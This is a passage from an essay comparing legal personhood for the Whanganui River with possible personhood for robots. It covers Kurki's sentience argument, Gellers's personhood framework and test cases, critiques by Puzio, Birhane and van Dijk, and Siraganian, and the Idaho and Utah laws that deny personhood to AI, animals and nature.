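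Basbøll has good evidence in section 13, which describes Te Awa Tupua as "comprised of many elements and communities". But the same section gives the iwi and hapū a responsibility *to* Te Awa Tupua, which sounds like a relationship between two parties. Shareholders can also usually vote to wind up a company and divide what is left, whereas none of these four sections gives the communities such a power over the river. A trust is a closer comparison. Basbøll also says that the watercourse itself has no rights under the Act. The rights of a whole needn't belong to its parts, but the river is a major part of this one. He has a stronger case when he denies that Parliament gave rights to something wholly separate from human beings.

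Kurki, who lists nature and AI systems among the emerging categories of legal personhood, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He separates a bundle of rights and duties, which he calls a legal platform, from whoever holds them. Parliament can create a platform and name it Te Awa Tupua. In Kurki's view it cannot make the river the holder simply by saying so, and his argument runs as follows:

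1. Even a passive legal person, such as an infant, must be able to hold claims against others.
2. Breaking a duty owed to the holder of a claim wrongs that holder, so only a being that others can wrong can hold claims.
3. Others can wrong only a being that has a stake in how things go for it, which requires sentience.
4. A river is not sentient, so it cannot be a passive legal person.

A river can't be an active legal person either, because it has no intentions. If the Whanganui flooded a farm, the guardians could pay compensation out of Te Awa Tupua's funds, but asking whether the river had foreseen the damage would make no sense. Kurki thinks the guardians owe their duties to the sentient beings, human and animal, that depend on the river, rather than to the river itself. He makes an exception for organised groups such as companies, which consist of people and so can act collectively and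 have interests.

Kurki accepts that the Act is valid law and may be good law. He thinks direct personhood for a river is a legal fiction, but lawyers have long found such fictions useful. For example, Germany's commercial code treats a buyer who fails to return goods in time as having accepted them, whether or not the buyer did. Calling the river a person can likewise be worthwhile because it respects the Māori view of the river.

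The argument depends mostly on its third step, which many environmental ethicists would reject because a tree can do well or badly without feeling anything. Gunkel can't easily accept it either, since he argues that the test of suffering fails. If the step is correct, though, a sentient robot could be a legal person in its own right, while a river never could. A newborn child would then be a better precedent for that robot than a river. The river would be a precedent for a robot without feelings that lawmakers want to treat as a person for somebody else's benefit.

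Gellers replied on Twitter that the scholarship behind Basbøll's post disappointed him. Basbøll then recommended three articles on the Act and admitted that they present it as somewhat more novel than he did, but he kept to his conclusion. Gunkel generously pointed his critic to Kurki's *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, which contains a very similar argument about the river and so strengthened Basbøll's case.

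Gunkel can concede much of this, because he already regards legal personhood as a device, and a device that consists of some funds and two officials can still bring a lawsuit. But on that view, the Act is poor evidence that lawmakers can do without the division into persons and things. Parliament kept the division and classed Te Awa Tupua as a person. The Heinrich Böll Foundation calls the Act "quite conservative and orthodox" in some senses.

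Legal personhood also serves very different purposes. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) reports that a coalition of Indigenous tribes granted it to the Colorado River in the same week that the governor of Puerto Rico granted it to zygotes. Many people would welcome one of these decisions and oppose the other, so precedent alone can't justify granting personhood again.

### Copying the Act for a robot

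Legislators who wanted to protect a care robot that has worked for years in a nursing home could use the Te Awa Tupua Act as a model. They could declare the robot a legal person in one sentence, as section 14 does for the river. Following section 18, they could create an office held by two guardians, one appointed by the government and one by the residents. The guardians could sue a visitor who smashed the robot, or pay damages to a resident it dropped. They would need money or insurance to pay those damages, because otherwise the injured resident could sue the robot but collect nothing. The legislators could also copy the limits on the river's rights, and require the home's managers to "have particular regard to" the robot's status before scrapping it.

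Ownership would be harder to resolve, because nobody disputes that the nursing home owns the robot, whereas the Whanganui settlement avoided a dispute about who owned the river. The legislature would have to buy the robot or make it a legal person that someone else owns. The second option would be close to the Roman slavery that Gunkel rejects.

Section 12 would also cause trouble. The river's course from the mountains to the sea existed before the statute. The robot's body might be in the nursing home while its software ran on a company's servers, where the same program controlled four hundred other bodies and changed with every update. The drafters could choose either the body or the program as their legal person. Replacing the program might then count as killing the person if they had chosen the program, or as medical treatment if they had chosen the body.

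They could not meaningfully copy section 13, which records a connection between a river and communities that had lived with it for centuries before Parliament acted. The residents may be fond of the robot, and Gunkel would take their fondness seriously, but none of them has reason to say "I am the robot and the robot is me," and putting those words in a statute would not make them true.

The robot's guardians would then have to work out what to ask for. The Whanganui's guardians can ask for clean water and a natural flow, and people and fish will suffer without them. If the robot feels nothing, its guardians might ask for repairs, but mainly because the residents need a robot that works. If it does feel something, they would have to find out what it feels, and the river's statute would not help them do that.

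Some software might be better suited to the role of guardian than to that of the river, which the guardians represent. The artists behind the terra0 project imagined a forest that sells licences to log its own trees through automated contracts and eventually buys itself with the proceeds. Kurki comments that the forest does none of this. If there is an agent in the scheme, it is the algorithm or the people who programmed it.

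## How have Gellers and others extended the comparison, and who rejects it?

Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, came to robots from environmental law. His previous book was about environmental rights in national constitutions. In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers (2021) narrows the machine question by asking under what conditions *some* robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights. He proposes a framework that people could apply to a particular robot, which Gunkel doesn't offer.

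Gellers first looks for a single criterion that would settle the matter. He examines six properties, including consciousness, sentience and dignity, and finds problems with defining or detecting each. He then considers three ways in which people relate to nonhumans. The first is societal need, which is why courts treat companies and ships as persons. It is flexible, but judges tend to invoke it only after harm has occurred. The second is anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in other things, which is nearly universal but much stronger in some people than in others. The third is kinship, which as the Cree or the Māori understand it can include many kinds of nonhumans, but a judge from outside those traditions may not know how to apply it. Gellers thinks the relational criteria generally work better than the properties, but that none of the nine is enough alone.

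### The animal and nature cases

Gellers finds court rulings more useful than animal rights theory, which he calls "tangled and irresolute". In *Karnail Singh*, an Indian High Court gave rights to the entire animal kingdom to fight environmental destruction. A Colombian judge granted a writ of habeas corpus, the traditional remedy for unlawful imprisonment, to a captive bear called Chucho. Another Indian High Court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons, partly because of what the rivers mean to Hindus. In the nature cases, the judges drew on foreign law, religious belief, Indigenous ideas and what they thought society needed, without asking which morally important properties a river has.

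Indian courts have also recognised idols as legal persons. In one respect an idol is a better precedent for a robot than a river is, because people make idols.

Gellers admits that the judges' reasoning was reactive and local, "hardly a portable recipe". Some of the rulings were also short-lived. India's Supreme Court suspended the order on the Ganges within months, and Colombia's Constitutional Court later decided against Chucho. The judges were responding to dirty rivers and disappearing species, and Gellers wonders whether they would go as far for machines, where the need is less urgent.

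### The framework

Before building his framework, Gellers argues that moral and legal personhood need separate inquiries, and that the legal one is easier. He also argues that a being can hold rights without being capable of duties, as infants do. In his view, both properties and relationships matter, but the properties that count are those a being appears to have when others interact with it. He then distinguishes four kinds of personhood and lists the factors relevant to each.

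| Kind of personhood | What bears on it | What that includes |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Mentality | Consciousness, intentionality, sentience |
| Moral | Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility, will |
| Legal | Capacity and utility | The ability to hold rights and burdens; practical reasons for recognition |
| Relational | Contextuality and physicality | The being's place in its social and ecological surroundings; what it is made of and how it looks to others |

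Someone applying the framework first decides whether moral or legal personhood is at stake. In a moral inquiry, they ask what qualities the robot seems to have to the people around it, how much each quality matters in that setting, and what sort of relationship has developed. The answers affect its relational personhood, which affects its claim to moral personhood. If the robot qualifies and can answer for its actions separately from its programmers and users, it may be a moral agent. Otherwise it is probably a moral patient. In a legal inquiry, the robot may qualify because of its capacities, the practical benefits of recognising it, or both.

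Gellers calls his devices "menus, not quadratic equations" and sets no minimum score. Any quality can be present to a greater or lesser degree, and its weight depends on the context.

Gellers departs from Gunkel here, although he credits Gunkel and Coeckelbergh with putting the encounter before the properties. He thinks they understate how much properties shape an encounter. More importantly, Gunkel distrusts testing because each single test fails, while Gellers responds to those failures by considering more factors at once. This doesn't answer Gunkel's doubts about other minds. If nobody can tell whether a robot is conscious, considering a dozen other factors as well doesn't settle whether it is. Gellers can use how conscious the robot *seems* instead, but that partly depends on who is observing it.

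The legal part of the framework is stronger, since a legislature can judge whether recognition would be useful without knowing what a robot feels. But the framework works better as a checklist than as a test, because it sets no thresholds, and two judges could agree on every entry for the same robot and still reach opposite verdicts.

### Fi-Do and Pat

Gellers also proposes a "critical environmental ethic" to guide how people should behave and which rights are worth granting. It treats humans, other creatures and machines as parts of one ecology and covers whatever is vulnerable within it, but gives humans a special duty to protect because of their unique abilities. It takes Indigenous worldviews as seriously as Western law and requires attention to inequality and power. Gellers adapts Leopold's maxim, holding that an action is right when it tends to bring inclusion, compassion and resilience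 to everything present. He does not go as far as Floridi's information ethics, which he thinks includes too much.

His first test case is a robot dog. An elderly woman who lives alone and has lost much of her sight to cataracts buys one and names it Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She talks to it all day, and it barks back and settles beside her on the couch. While she is out shopping, a burglar takes its charging station, and Fi-Do goes dead.

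A test based on sentience, or on being a subject-of-a-life, would quickly rule out Fi-Do. Gellers instead considers that the woman has named the robot, feels close to it and hears it yelp when it bumps into a wall. She might also live in a society that gives dogs and technology spiritual value. He counts Fi-Do as vulnerable because it depends on others for its power. For legal personhood, he asks whether letting Fi-Do be a party to a lawsuit would deter burglars or encourage people to treat live animals better. He doesn't say whether Fi-Do is a person, but it might be if enough of these considerations favour it. Legislators or judges would then define its rights.

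The burglar has wronged the woman, and nearly everything on Gellers's list concerns her. If the aim is to protect people like her, a heavier penalty for stealing companion robots would do that without making the robot a second plaintiff. Fi-Do is also vulnerable in a different way from a real dog. A dog left without food would suffer and then die, but Fi-Do would work as before once somebody bought a new charger.

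The second case is Pat, a humanoid sex robot whose lonely owner has come to love it and takes it out as a companion. One day on the subway, the owner hits Pat in the face, ashamed of having been unable to perform sexually the evening before. Other passengers are horrified, and some think Pat is human until the authorities arrive. Gellers again leaves personhood open. It depends on how conscious or intelligent Pat seems to the owner and passengers, and on whether recognizing Pat's personhood would strengthen norms against domestic violence. Pat's silicone and steel could also matter if an Indigenous community believed that spirits live in the raw materials.

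Gellers calls the blow itself "unequivocally unjust and, therefore, unethical" because the owner displayed power over a vulnerable nonhuman. But he doesn't first establish that Pat is a moral patient, something that can be wronged. If Pat isn't one, the owner has not treated Pat unjustly, however ugly the scene was.

### Puzio's larger household

Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente, also wants one ethics for people, animals and robots. In *Not Relational Enough?*, Puzio (2024) argues that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have not gone far enough. She calls their view an "as-if properties approach" because they think people first respond to a robot and then attribute qualities such as intelligence to it. The robot no longer needs to have those qualities, but they are still modelled on human beings. Puzio also worries about an ethics that depends on how something appears to somebody,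 because dignity is supposed to protect people whatever others think of them.

Puzio calls her alternative "eco-relational", from the Greek *oikos*, or house, which she imagines people sharing with animals and machines. She would begin by changing what philosophers mean by a property. Abilities belong to particular bodies in particular surroundings, so it makes no sense to call a dolphin unintelligent because it can't operate a computer. Birds that return to a feeding place have a kind of knowledge, even without consulting a picture of a map. Puzio prefers to say that creatures know and understand things, with help, rather than that they possess intelligence. She argues that much of what people now regard as human intelligence would not exist without computers.

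Puzio makes the same argument about actions. A surgeon who operates with a robot such as the da Vinci system steers it from a console, but the machine makes some movements possible and limits others, and the team has to communicate differently. She calls the operation a "hybrid action" and concludes that ideas of autonomy and responsibility based on a single human acting alone need revising.

Puzio's argument describes an operating theatre well, but it bears on agency much more than on patiency, the "other question" that Gunkel accused his field of neglecting. If the robot's arm cut an artery, investigators would need to examine the robot as well as the surgeon. But the patient is the one harmed, and calling the operation a hybrid action gives no reason to think that anyone could harm the robot. Reading glasses also change what a surgeon can do, but that is no reason to think that anyone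 could harm the glasses.

### Are robots the wrong kind of thing?

Abeba Birhane, then a researcher at University College Dublin, and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher at Twente, draw on the same philosophers as Puzio but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), they agree that people are thoroughly entangled with their tools but deny that the relationship is symmetrical. A blind person's cane extends that person's body but has no experience of its own. Robots, they argue, are likewise part of how people live, not beings that live alongside them. Because both sides accept entanglement, it cannot by itself settle what people owe to robots.

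Birhane and van Dijk say that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. Human beings are, because they have lived, embodied experience. Birhane and van Dijk believe that animals are too, though they leave animals for another occasion. This rules out the comparison between robots and animals. Since nobody can dehumanise something that was never human, it also rules out Bryson's suggestion that robots should be slaves.

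Birhane and van Dijk credit Gunkel with not relying on imagined sentient machines of the future, but they reject his claim that social robots raise a question about moral standing because they share people's emotional space. They reply that people can fall in love with an espresso machine, and that this is at most a reason to look after it. They object more strongly to his use of history. Gunkel points out that people once counted slaves, women and foreigners as less than human, and he suspects that the same kind of thinking lies behind the exclusion of machines. Birhane and van Dijk answer that slavery was wrong precisely because owners used people as machines, so putting robots on that list degrades the human beings already on it.

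Gunkel can accept the complaint and still argue, more modestly, that people who were sure about whom to exclude have often been wrong, though they also seem to have been right to exclude stones and clocks.

Their best argument uses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a man who was only acting. Some were still distressed long afterwards. Birhane and van Dijk compare the robot to the actor. A person who abuses a robot may become a worse person, and society may have reason to discourage the habit, but the robot is not a victim. This explains the scene on the subway better than Gellers does, because the passengers' horror was real and the owner's conduct was alarming whether or not anything bad happened to Pat.

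The comparison depends on knowing that the robot feels nothing. Milgram knew this about his actor because he had arranged the performance. Birhane and van Dijk rely on the claim that machines lack lived experience, which they doubt any machine will ever have. This makes lived experience a qualifying property, so they are using the properties approach, and Gunkel can ask how they would detect it. Their claim that nobody could grant a robot rights can apply only to moral rights, since American states have already given delivery robots the legal rights of pedestrians.

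Birhane and van Dijk also complain that talk of robot rights draws attention away from people whom actual AI systems harm through biased decisions, exploited labour and loss of privacy. In 2024 they repeated the charge with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, calling the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen" (quoted in Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). It is hard to say whether such talk displaces work on those harms, though the literature that Harris and Anthis reviewed was small. Gellers's ethic also requires attention to violence against marginalised people. But his conclusions in both of his test cases depend mostly on human interests, which is roughly what Birhane and van Dijk would expect.

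### Siraganian's case against robots and rivers together

Lisa Siraganian, a humanities professor at Johns Hopkins University, objects to personhood for rivers as well as robots. In *Two Problems with Personhood*, Siraganian (2026) argues that the newer kinds of legal person are all variations on the company. Corporate personhood in American law developed partly through constitutional amendments meant to protect former slaves, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court held that companies could exercise free speech rights through political spending. Siraganian objects that such persons gain rights but few duties, because they cannot understand that they ought to do anything. She also thinks that a category wide enough for companies, trees and robots has to leave out most of what makes a human being a person. Gunkel invokes Thomas Taylor's parody of women's rights, which joked that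 the rights of vegetables and minerals would come next, and Siraganian sees a real problem behind the joke.

*Lisa Siraganian, "The Problem of Personhood"*, New Books Network's summary of the book the excerpt comes from, gives the example of Sophia, a humanoid robot that Saudi Arabia announced as a citizen in 2017. According to the summary, citizenship made Sophia a legal subject without the duties that would protect people from the robot. The example is weak evidence because, as Liebman notes, the Saudi government never released any document confirming the grant of citizenship, which was probably a publicity stunt.

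The Whanganui is also a poor example. The Te Awa Tupua Act gives the river duties and liabilities as well as rights, and appoints people to meet them. Siraganian's worry fits robots better, because a manufacturer could use a robot's personhood to avoid paying for the harm it does. Artificial beings, unlike rivers, could also be mass-produced. Liebman warns that a programmer might one day create billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. If they had votes, whoever controlled them could swing an election.

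Siraganian distinguishes the case for nature from the case for machines. *Tool or Colleague?*, also adapted from her book, explains that Christopher Stone wanted legal standing for streams so that people could act on their environmental values. He didn't need to claim that a stream intends anything. Recent advocates of personhood for AI more often infer how the law should treat the technology from how people already deal with it. Gunkel's relational approach also infers a thing's status from how people encounter it, so her criticism applies to him too. She quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who thought that nobody can treat the same thing as both a tool and a colleague. That is too strong as a general rule, since a police officer may well treat a dog as both, though a dog, unlike a machine, has a life outside its job.

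Siraganian would rather base the protection of animals and the environment on human responsibilities, through arrangements such as trusts and stewardship. Under a trust, identifiable people owe the duties. The Whanganui settlement already works much like a trust, so the dispute about that river is partly over what to call the settlement.

### Idaho and Utah

Two American states have each passed a law denying personhood to animals, nature and AI. Matthew Liebman, who teaches animal law at the University of San Francisco, has studied how the laws came about. Under Idaho's 2022 statute, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The first draft said only "animals", which arguably included humans, and it had no exception for companies. The sponsor, the Republican representative Tammy Nichols, fixed both problems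 in a second bill.

Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The prohibition binds courts, the legislature, local governments and agencies. Utah also defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or other person under state law. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, challenged the statute. A trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

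Nichols admitted that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". She said the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her, and she warned about groups using personhood to keep natural resources out of use. Her examples were a tree in Georgia that supposedly owns itself, an orangutan called Sandra, and a planned brothel in Texas whose robot workers, she said, were about to get labour rights. Liebman checked all three and found that no court has ever ruled on the tree's ownership and that an Argentine appeal court had already cancelled the finding that Sandra was a person. He found no sign that anyone in Texas had proposed rights for the robots.

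Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah bill, complained that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. Residents who wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake spoke against the bill. One senator replied that the legislature could give the lake rights without calling it a person. Across the two states, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the laws, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them.

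Both legislatures excluded other nonhumans from personhood but kept it for companies, the kind of nonhuman person that troubles Siraganian most. When an Idaho senator asked how this was consistent, Nichols answered only that her bill would not affect companies.

The legislators grouped robots, cows and lakes together in these laws because none of them is human, which doesn't show that they have the same kind of claim. Liebman also points out that both states already require owners to give certain animals food and water and forbid people to torture them. He counts these protections, which neither state repealed, as legal rights. On the most common theory, such rights would make the animals legal persons of a limited kind. The hearings he describes produced no comparable protection for any AI system, so the exclusion leaves a cow and a robot in very different positions.

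The laws can block even a good argument for one member of the group. If researchers established that an AI system suffers, a judge in Utah still could not recognise it as a legal person. Nor can a judge there recognise a cow as one, despite ample evidence that cows suffer.

Other states have considered similar bills. In 2023, North Dakota legislators introduced one that would have denied personhood to AI, animals, the environment and corporations, but they replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. In 2020, Florida barred local governments from recognising rights of nature after residents of Orange County tried to establish rights for two rivers. The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, which campaigns for such rights, lists Ohio, Florida and Utah among the states that have outlawed them.
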